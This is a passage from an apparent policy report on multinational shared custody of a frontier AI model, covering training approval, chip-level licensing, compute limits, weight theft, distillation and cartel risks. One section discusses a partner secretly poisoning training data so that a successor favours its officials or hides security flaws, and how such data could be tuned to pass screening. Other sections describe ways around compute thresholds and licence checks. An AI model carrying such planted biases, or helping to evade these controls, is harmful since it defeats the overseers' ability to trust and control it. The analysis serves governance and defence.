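The locked model can also help build its replacement. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over that period, so part of the rise may be due to OpenAI's researchers learning what to delegate. The agents also performed unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex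 coding tasks for inference software.

METR has tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This was not a controlled experiment. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, a conclusion Mowshowitz (2026) highlights in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

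Suppose one member used the shared model for AI research for six months and the others did not. At 1.9 times the usual rate, that member would do more than 11 months' worth of work and finish about five months ahead. The true lead would probably be smaller, since AI assistance may not explain the whole speedup. Still, a member could get ahead of its partners just by using the shared model.

### Six points where members could require consent

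Training a model takes many decisions, and the members could claim a say in each of them:

| Stage | What the members would approve | How they could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The chips and the total number of operations | Chip counts, power meters and billing records |
| Data | A fixed list of datasets | Digital fingerprints, samples and small test models |
| Specification | The written description of how the model should behave | Reading it, then testing the model against it |
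| Reinforcement learning | The practice tasks and how software scores them | A signed log of every change |
| Evaluation | The tests and the pass marks | Each member adds tests of its own |
| Final copy | Encryption of the weights and erasure of all other copies | Witnesses, though they can't prove that no copy remains |

Of the inputs to training, compute is the easiest to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al.) points out that chips are physical and countable, whereas people can share data and algorithms almost freely.

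The specification is mainly a political problem. MacAskill's draft treaty would require a major decision to limit what goes into the AI's "constitution". Starting with limits seems sensible, because nine governments could probably agree that the model must not deceive their inspectors or help one member attack another. They would find it much harder to agree on how it should discuss abortion or a disputed border. They could leave those topics to national versions, but then somebody in each country would need permission to fine-tune the weights.

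The model's behavior would also depend on how engineers turn the agreed text into example conversations and scoring rules. A rule such as "respect lawful orders from member governments" could produce quite different models, depending on whose orders appear in the examples. Members who want joint control of the specification therefore need to see the training material as well.

Much of that material goes into reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers find broken tasks and badly designed scoring rules during the run, and six governments couldn't vote on every repair. The governments could instead require engineers from two different member states to sign each change before it takes effect. Inspectors would review the log every week or so.

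People will probably have to write most of the tests too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The need for people to write tests limits how quickly members could approve a new model, even if AI does much of the work of building it. Each member should also keep some of its tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass them.

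A successor model needs protection before its training ends. Developers save the weights regularly during training so that they can resume after a fault. A 90-day run that saved them every six hours would leave 360 copies, and the last few dozen would be nearly as good as the finished model. Members would have to encrypt every copy or divide the model among themselves before training started.

### Several signatures for one training run

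Sastry and colleagues suggest that several parties could jointly control risky training runs. A run would start only if all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. With nine states and a quorum of six, it might work like this:

1. The developer writes a plan for the run. It lists the chips, the maximum number of operations, and digital fingerprints of the code, the data and the specification.
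2. Each state reviews the plan and, if it agrees, signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, but only that state can produce it.
3. The cluster's control software counts the valid signatures and starts the run if there are at least six.
4. If the developer changes the data or code, the fingerprints no longer match, and it has to ask for new signatures.

Requiring signatures before a training run is a weaker form of control than splitting the key to a finished model. An encrypted file is useless without its key, but chips can train a model without any signatures. Whoever runs the cluster could replace the control software and continue training.

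*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical mechanisms for controlling AI computing and gave multiparty approval the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative". Nobody had built a prototype by April 2026. Ansari lists open questions, including who chooses the signatories, how they manage their keys and what happens when one doesn't reply.

Waiting for members to approve a training plan could be expensive. If the leading cluster costs $20.6 billion in 2028, as the bridge-power blueprint projects, and its chips stay useful for four years, each idle day wastes about $14 million. A state that took an extra week to read the plan would cost the group nearly $100 million, unless the cluster had other work. A deadline would help, but members would have to decide whether silence counts as approval or refusal. For training, refusal seems the safer default,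 because a mistaken approval may be impossible to reverse, while a late one costs money.

### Chips that stop without a licence

The members could build the signature requirement into the chips to prevent the operator from ignoring it. James Petrie and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG. As Ansari describes it, a second processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going in and out. It would count operations, keep verifiable records of training and enforce an operating licence that expired after a set time. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

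All the governments in a defined group, or a majority of them, would have to approve each training licence. In a custody arrangement, the members might issue licences for one week of training at a time. If they found a problem in the third week, they could let the licence lapse without sending anyone to the data center, much as keyholders could for a running model.

Petrie has also designed a simpler version in which thousands of small off-switches on the chip each control a piece of essential circuitry. Each switch takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. But the keys for checking licences are fixed in the chip when it is made. If a government left the group or lost its signing key, the other members might need new chips to remove its key, unless the designers had allowed for this.

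Nobody has made a working prototype of this kind of chip either. Petrie and colleagues wrote that they were "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but expected early versions to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. Work that started at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

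Any agreement in the next few years would have to rely on cruder methods. Ansari considers physical inspection, cloud companies' records and rough monitoring of electricity use ready now. Software has also identified AI training from a computer's activity with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise a training run. For the shared run, members could put inspectors in the building and give staff from several states control of the power supply, but secret runs elsewhere would be harder to find.

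Ansari argues that, as in nuclear inspections, the hardware should be designed to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. That standard suits training better than finished weights. A thief can copy weights in half an hour, but a large training run takes weeks, so the other members could still act on a warning. The standard only works if they have agreed on how to respond.

Another objection is political, because whoever can disable chips remotely has power over every country that depends on them. Requiring several governments to agree would spread that power, but Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement. The chips would still come from American designers, whose government might demand a way around the licences.

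### The 10^27 limit

The draft treaty in MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would let a member train a model using more than 10^27 FLOP only if the organization approved and the developer accepted checks that the model was not learning to meaningfully automate AI research.

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Based on the October 2025 chip counts given earlier, the United States could reach the limit in 27 days using all 1,079,000 of its chips. The other G7 countries, with 79,000 between them, would need about a year. The rule would therefore mainly restrict American companies at first, and the United States might be able to approve their runs with its own votes.

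Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continued, the treaty would have to lower its limit over time to keep the same capability out of reach:

limit after t years = 10^27 / 2^(12t/8)

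After two years, the limit would be 1.25 × 10^26, and after three, 4.4 × 10^25, about what Meta used to train Llama 3. If AI research assistants doubled the pace, so that the requirement halved every four months, the limit after three years would be 2 × 10^24, a tenth of what GPT-4 took. A rule that strict would cover many harmless projects, and Sastry and colleagues advise excluding small-scale computing from this kind of control.

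The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is meant to single out the leading models, which use more computation each year, so some researchers want to raise it to 10^26. A custody treaty's limit has to come down instead, because the treaty is meant to keep a particular capability under joint control.

Developers can also get around a threshold without better algorithms. Ansari summarises four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

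- fine-tuning an existing model
- reusing a larger model's abilities, for example through distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs
- enlarging a model after its initial training
- giving a finished model more computing time to work on each question.

The second is the most serious for custody, because members have lawful access to a very capable model. One of them could collect the shared model's answers and use them to train its own model with 10^26 FLOP, well within the limit. The treaty could close this loophole by adding a parent model's training compute to its descendant's. If the shared model had taken 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the new model would count as 5.1 × 10^27 FLOP and need approval. Inspectors would still have to work out where the training data came from, which is a good reason to limit how much output each user can collect.

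The capability check may be a better safeguard than the threshold, but it is hard to define. OpenAI counts how many delegated tasks its agents finish. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, where "leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Those figures measure different things, and neither shows where "meaningfully automate" begins.

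Read strictly, the check may already be out of date. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If the treaty took effect now, members would have to either forbid models like the ones they already use or define the prohibited ability as one that models have not yet reached.

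### Changes that a partner could hide

One partner could sign the agreed plan and still secretly try to influence the successor, for example by making it favour that partner's officials or leave certain security flaws unreported. If that model then helped build the next one, the change could carry over.

Screening the training data would catch clumsy attempts to corrupt the model. But a partner might keep revising its data until it passed, and the data could still make the model behave badly. Members therefore shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that the data is safe.

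The group could make this harder by limiting resubmissions and keeping its screening methods secret from whoever supplies the data. It could also train small models with and without each partner's contribution and compare how they behave. These tests would take fairly little computation. If each used 0.1% as much as the main run, nine of them would add less than 1%. But a small model might not show a problem that appears in a large one.

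Members could also check whether the developer had trained the model on the approved data. In the "proof-of-learning" methods that Ansari reviews, the developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector repeats the training for one interval and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 100 of them, chosen at random, which adds about 10% to the computation. If a partner has slipped unapproved data into ten intervals, the inspectors have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only one interval, the chance is 10%. The method also can't detect harmful data that everyone has approved.

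All these checks require the partners to see how the model is trained, which many developers regard as their most valuable secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that this can be difficult even when a company invites inspectors in. METR saw the evidence, but before publication Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

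Inspection would be harder for states, because several might have AI companies of their own, and inspectors who learn enough to detect a hidden change would also learn a lot about how to build a frontier model. The group could use a small joint team, keep its members apart from their national laboratories and bar them from similar work afterwards, as MAGIC would. This would leak less knowledge, but each government would have to trust a few people whose evidence it can't see.

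### Amodei's proposed waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training.

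Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. The aim is to slow down enough to manage what Amodei considers the most dangerous period.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Constantin reports that Amodei calls this an experiment and may extend it. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, until January, to improve their security and alignment.

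Such a wait would fit well with shared custody. The members would have two or three months to test a new model and vote on its uses before it influenced anything else. They could also enforce the wait on the shared model more easily than a regulator could on a private one, by refusing to approve AI research as a class of use until the period ended. Members would disagree about what counts as AI research, since a tool that speeds up ordinary data processing may speed up training too.

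How much a developer loses by waiting depends on what its competitors do in the meantime. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons at the frontier grow by about 9% in 14 days, 46% in 60 days and 77% in 90 days. A developer that waited alone could lose much of its lead because, as Amodei notes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would solve this among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. Similarly, a custody agreement would not bind developers outside its membership.

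### Freeze, approve each generation, or approve a programme

The members could agree to freeze the model and train no successor. This rule is the easiest to check because any large training run would be a violation in itself, as uranium mining would have been under the 1946 plan. But the members would fall behind any outsider who kept training, by roughly a factor of ten in time horizon after the first year, and each member would have a growing reason to break the agreement. A freeze therefore makes sense only alongside a wide ban on outside development, such as MAGIC's, or as a short emergency measure.

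The members could instead approve a continuing programme, agreeing on a budget, a specification and a set of limits for perhaps two years. Joint staff or a contractor would train new models within them. This would be the fastest of the three rules, but it would shift real control from the governments to the people running the programme, because a new model would go ahead unless enough members acted to stop it. Small risks would also build up. If each generation had a 2% chance of acquiring a harmful change that nobody noticed, and later models inherited it, the chance that the sixth generation carried at least one such change would be about 11%.

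Approving each generation would keep the decision with the members. If training took 90 days, testing 60 days, and negotiating and voting a month, the members could produce about two generations a year. Each vote would give unhappy members a chance to demand something in return for their consent. With the six-of-nine quorum and the 10% refusal rate used earlier, only 0.8% of votes would fail if members refused independently. But if the five members of the Five Eyes alliance always voted together and refused 10% of the time, at least one of the year's two votes would fail in about 19% of years.

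Approving each generation separately still looks like the best rule for large steps, while a standing programme could handle security fixes and minor updates. The members would need to define a large step by what a model can do as well as by how much computation its training used, for the same reasons that the 10^27 limit is weak. They could also use each approval to decide what happens to the older model, such as whether to give national bodies the licensed copies described earlier.

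This rule depends on new generations taking months to train. If AI assistance cut training to six weeks, the 60-day wait would last longer than the training. The members could then keep the wait and let outsiders gain on them, or shorten it and approve models they had barely tested.

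## Whether shared custody stops dangerous capability from spreading

Outsiders can narrow a custody group's lead by training their own models or by copying the group's. Someone could steal the weights, an insider could leak them, or a rival could train a copy on the model's answers. Shared custody can do a fair amount to prevent such copying, but it does little to stop a developer outside the agreement from reaching the same capability independently and perhaps publishing the result.

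### Theft and the five security levels

A thief who has a model's weights needs very little else to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists only two other requirements. The first is computing power for inference, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The second is the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights.

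RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank developers by the strongest attacker they could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group of about ten people with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading cyber power, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
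| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that most frontier developers have just finished SL2 and are moving toward SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4. This is the speaker's guess, since developers don't publish their levels. If the estimate is right, most frontier developers could not reliably keep out a capable state.

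The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for frontier AI facilities to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first version has 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. A custody group building a new data center could include these controls from the start. But in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the think tank IFP expects AI models to increasingly help hackers with few resources, so a site that stops a criminal gang today may not stop the same gang in two years.

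A state also has a strong financial reason to try. Even the $1 billion operation in RAND's top category costs less than a sixth of the $6.6 billion that the bridge-power blueprint projects for the leading training run in 2028.

Splitting the key makes the stored file very hard to steal, but it doesn't raise the security level of the data center where the model runs. The file's size offers some protection there, because the model's answers are tiny by comparison and the site can cap outbound traffic without blocking them. A cap wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, but it would slow theft over the network. Without one, two terabytes can leave over a fast link in 27 minutes. Suppose a site sends out 100 million answers a day of two kilobytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total, and its hardware blocks anything beyond that. A thief who hid stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need 1,000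 days to get the whole file out. A compressed copy might take a quarter of that time, which is still long enough for the model to become outdated.

### Insiders and the number of partners

At least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked irreversibly by the time RAND published its report. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of the company's models. Both companies had given complete copies to outsiders, who seem to have leaked them.

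The main objection to having many partners is that more people could leak the model. Suppose 200 people at one organisation can each reach a readable copy, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 18% a year. If nine states each have a copy and 200 such people, it rises to about 83%.

Defenders of shared custody can reply that partners don't need readable copies. With a quorum of six, a thief has to obtain six key shares, which has a 0.006% chance under the earlier assumptions. Each data center with readable weights adds far more risk, 2% a year in the earlier example. Adding a keyholder therefore makes theft harder if the quorum rises with the membership, but adding a site with readable weights or a person who can read them makes it easier.

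A model controlled by a single company can also be held in several places. Anthropic's Claude models already run in the data centers of several cloud companies, so a custody group with two well-guarded sites might have fewer readable copies than a company does now.

Training methods are harder for partners to share safely. In a later report, RAND explains that research insights are in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Splitting a key doesn't protect these insights, and inspectors who supervise a successor model's training would eventually learn some of them and take that knowledge home.

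### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Urenco faced the problem of keeping uranium enrichment technology from spreading. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors need, and can enrich it further for bombs. The three governments pooled their research, shared the plants' costs and output, and set up a joint committee to supervise the project.

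Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around these controls through a subcontractor. In 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. A Dutch colleague, Frits Veerman, suspected Khan and reported him. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975, but that December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of who made the parts.

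Pakistan then bought equipment from some of Urenco's suppliers and built an enrichment plant, which produced material for its nuclear weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The Urenco partners failed to control who read the designs their engineers shared. Khan saw the most sensitive documents because someone needed a translator. The Dutch authorities were watching him but let him leave, and the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers later said the CIA had asked them not to arrest him. Export controls then failed to stop the sale of parts. A better voting rule would not have prevented these failures. Another leak came around 1990, when Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German contractor to Urenco, sold centrifuge designs to Iraq.

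Projects under one government also leak. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, gave the Soviet Union secrets from the wartime atomic bomb project at Los Alamos. But Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, did the same, so including a partner did add to the risk.

Urenco is better evidence about training methods than about weights. Engineers have to see a centrifuge's design to build one, but almost nobody needs to read a model's weights to use it. Urenco's owners eventually found a similar arrangement for their machines, supplying centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as "black boxes" that the plants can use without receiving the technology inside. But Pakistan needed years to turn Khan's designs into enriched uranium, and a thief with a model's weights and enough chips would not face that delay.

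### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights by training another model on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks.

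In a joint advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies and described a grey market of intermediaries that disguise where requests come from. They also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, when Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total because of the June shutdown. If the allegation is right, limiting access after a model's launch may be too late to stop its capabilities from spreading.

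How much distillation helps a rival is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it could make a developer's compute go several times further, but probably can't make up for having ten times less of it. Small copies also lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a competition mathematics test, while a copy with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. Developers still need to train a model through its own trial and error, which takes their own infrastructure.

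Custody members could make distillation harder by checking every user's identity and keeping the strongest model off the open market. But a member state would still have many lawful users. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens were enough to distill R1. If 10,000 officials each received 2,000 tokens a day (roughly 1,500 words), they would collect that much in 200 working days, and each official's use would look normal.

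The three American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A private company can do this to an anonymous account, but in a custody arrangement, joint staff would be deliberately giving worse answers to a partner's officials because they suspected them of copying. The partner might reasonably regard that as a breach of the agreement.

### Developers outside the agreement

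According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

A capability is also easier to match once a rival has shown that it is possible. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A custody group that announced a new capability would likewise show outsiders that it was possible, even if nobody leaked anything.

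Some of those outsiders publish their weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind proprietary ones by finding when a proprietary model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found a similar average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can complete.

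For hacking, the lag is somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes British government tests that put two open models from 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index in October and found the six-to-seven-month lag mentioned earlier. The tests differ too much to settle whether the gap is still closing.

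An average can also hide a large difference in the most dangerous skills. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. But in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

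These figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a custody group that kept its best model secret might have a longer lead. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open models have already reached the frontier and that expensive training gives no lasting advantage. The evidence fits the claim about training better than the claim about open models. Open models still trail the frontier, but recently by months rather than years.

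### How quickly an old capability becomes cheap

A capability also spreads further as it gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On a test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

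Suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reproduce today, and the same rate applied to that cost:

cost after t years = $1 billion / 13ᵗ

It would cost about $77 million after one year and $6 million after two. At first only a few states and companies could afford it, but after two years a wealthy criminal group might be able to.

There are good reasons to doubt that this rate applies to the cost of reproducing a capability. Roodman and Bye measured what it costs to run models, and some of the decline probably comes from competition reducing the premium that companies charge for a new capability. The decline also slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Running costs can fall because a developer has trained a smaller, more efficient model, but the cost of that training doesn't appear in the price of an answer. Someone reproducing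 a capability has to pay for training, failed experiments and skilled staff.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a slower decline in cost, 5- to 10-fold a year, also for running models. For training, the older estimate that computing requirements halve every eight months is more relevant. It implies a 2.8-fold fall each year, so the $1 billion capability would cost about $354 million after one year and $125 million after two, not counting savings from cheaper chips. The cost would take nearly five years to fall to $6 million. That estimate is from 2024, and AI assistance with research may have sped up the decline since then.

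Once somebody publishes a model with a dangerous capability, others no longer have to reproduce that capability and only have to pay to run the model. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

### Custody with and without outside limits

| Route | Shared custody alone | Custody with limits on outside development |
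|---|---|---|
| Theft | Protects the stored file well, but running copies depend on the security of the site | Could also leave a thief with fewer chips |
| Insider leaks | Helps if few people can read the weights; does little for training methods | Makes stolen methods harder to use in a large training run |
| Distillation | Slows it through identity checks and output limits | Could make an unapproved copy illegal, if inspectors find it |
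| Independent development | No direct effect | Could delay it for as long as governments enforce the limits |
| Published models | No effect on outside publishers | Could prevent new releases, but can't recall old ones |

If the recent lags continue, shared custody on its own would probably delay the spread of a capability by about three to seven months after release. The delay could be much longer for a capability that no other developer was close to reaching, but members would rarely know in advance how close others were.

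A longer delay requires some control over outsiders, such as MAGIC's ban on large training runs or limits built into chips. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so limits that bound only the nine founders in MacAskill's plan would miss the developers most likely to release their models' weights. An agreement that included China and the United States, which control most of the world's AI computing power, could cover most large training runs, but it would have to cover smaller ones as training methods improved.

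### What a few months are worth

The case for custody doesn't depend on a permanent delay. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which organisations with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. At METR's doubling rate, a seven-month lead means defenders' models can complete tasks nearly four times as long as attackers' models can. Each new generation of models could give defenders another head start.

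Private companies already provide much of this lead, so the benefit of custody is only what it adds. It could reduce the chance that a theft suddenly ends the lead. It could also give defenders in several countries access during those months. In June 2026, by contrast, American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign ones did.

If custody delays the spread of a dangerous capability, defenders still have to use the time well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A grid operator that takes six months to install a patch might gain nothing from having found the flaw early.

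Biology may be harder still. Companies that make DNA to order could improve their screening for dangerous sequences within a few months. But even the first COVID-19 vaccines, developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months to get from the published genetic sequence to emergency approval.

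## Whether shared custody becomes a cartel of powerful states

To delay the spread of a dangerous capability by more than a few months, a custody group would have to limit what outsiders can build. Those limits would also make outsiders dependent on the group, because they could not train a comparable model or buy one elsewhere. The members could then act as a cartel, restricting supply and keeping the gains for themselves.

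### How a custody group could act as a cartel

The best-known cartel of states is OPEC, whose members try to raise the price of oil by agreeing to produce less of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions OPEC as a precedent for a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading AI chips and release them gradually so that safety work has time to catch up. Sastry and colleagues warn that the reserve could give too much power to its member states or to the officials running it.

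A cartel could form without anyone breaking the rules, unlike capture, in which one member takes control of the shared model from its partners. All nine founders of Intelsat for AGI could vote fairly, guard their keys and agree to give Nigerian hospitals a model two years older than the one German hospitals use. Kill switches wouldn't prevent this, and split keys would make the cartel more stable. OPEC's members often exceed their quotas because each earns more by selling extra oil while the others hold back. But under a six-of-nine quorum, a founder that wanted to sell Nigeria cheap access to the newest model would need help from five partners.

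Antitrust law probably wouldn't help Nigeria either. In 1981 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against OPEC, partly because it didn't want to judge the acts of foreign states.

Some restrictions are reasonable, and one way to recognise them is to check whether members also apply them to their own citizens. A rule that bars companies everywhere from using the model to design viruses is probably about safety. Safety is a poor explanation for a rule that lets a Dutch seed company use the model to breed crops but bars a Kenyan competitor with equally good security.

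### MacAskill's argument for a coalition

MacAskill's plan for Forethought openly seeks at least a short-term monopoly, and MacAskill says it would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". The case for preferring this to a purely American project rests on two claims about the partners:

1. Each country would fear that the others might use AGI to disempower it, so the partners would probably demand checks and balances from the start.
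2. Few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats. A single country might happen to have such a leader, but the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to be one.

If each of nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting autocratic power, a project under one leader has a 10% chance of being run by someone who wants it. If all nine had equal votes, a majority of at least five would have to want autocratic power, and the chance of that is about 0.09%.

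But the United States would have 52% of the votes, so it would always hold the median vote, and the risk for ordinary decisions would still be 10%. The argument works much better for unlocking the weights, which takes six founders.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved fast enough, the first AGI project could gain a decisive advantage and become a de facto world government, which is why autocracy is a central worry. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly build an army, or disarm other powers. The note describes this scenario as speculative but plausible enough to plan for.

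It also defends leaving most countries out. Moving from one ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while expanding from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The note cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% agreed.

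These are much stronger reasons to expect the members to govern themselves democratically than to expect them to treat outsiders well. In 1939 Britain and France were democracies, but both ruled colonies where most people had no say in the government. A leader who doesn't want to be a dictator at home may still want cheaper medicines and a stronger army than the neighbours have, and voters may reward that.

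### Collusion, dependence and changes of regime

The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives a rough idea of how these nine governments might divide over a serious use of force. The United States, Britain and Australia sent troops, while Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands gave political support. Canada, Germany and New Zealand did not back the invasion. The six governments in favour would have been exactly enough to unlock the weights. Some might have acted differently if the decision had depended on them, and this is only one case, but it gives reason to doubt that a coalition of democracies would regularly block its strongest member.

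Even a veto may not help a state that depends on a stronger partner. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear technology, decides by consensus. In 2008 the United States asked it to exempt India from its export rules, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any of the 45 members could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that held out, but they gave in after American lobbying and an Indian statement reaffirming its moratorium on nuclear tests.

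MacAskill's founders would start with considerable leverage. The Netherlands, for example, could refuse to supply the machines that make advanced chips. But the plan's offer to the United States includes a secure supply chain, possibly with a guarantee that the most advanced chips go only to the joint project. The partners would therefore give up some of their leverage in return for votes and key shares. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, "without regard to alliances". A partner that relied on the shared model for its cyber defence would be wary of provoking the United States.

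A member could also stop being a democracy. *AGI and World Government* argues that the others could then oppose it. Suppose each founder has an independent 1% chance per year of becoming authoritarian and staying that way. Over the 19 years to 2045, when MacAskill's interim arrangement would end at the latest, the chances would be:

- at least one authoritarian founder: 82%
- at least four, enough to block any use of the model: 5.5%
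- at least six, enough to unlock it: 0.14%

One percent may be too high for countries like New Zealand, but the pattern is reassuring unless the founder that becomes authoritarian is the United States. It would still have 52% of the votes and half the chips.

Partners may also choose not to oppose an authoritarian member. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO in 1949, and Greece remained a member after its army seized power in 1967. The Council of Europe, which had no military role, was stricter, and Greece withdrew from it in 1969 to avoid expulsion. A custody group would have strategic reasons to behave more like NATO. MacAskill's draft makes excluding an applicant a major decision but sets out no procedure for expelling a member.

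### The case against a single project

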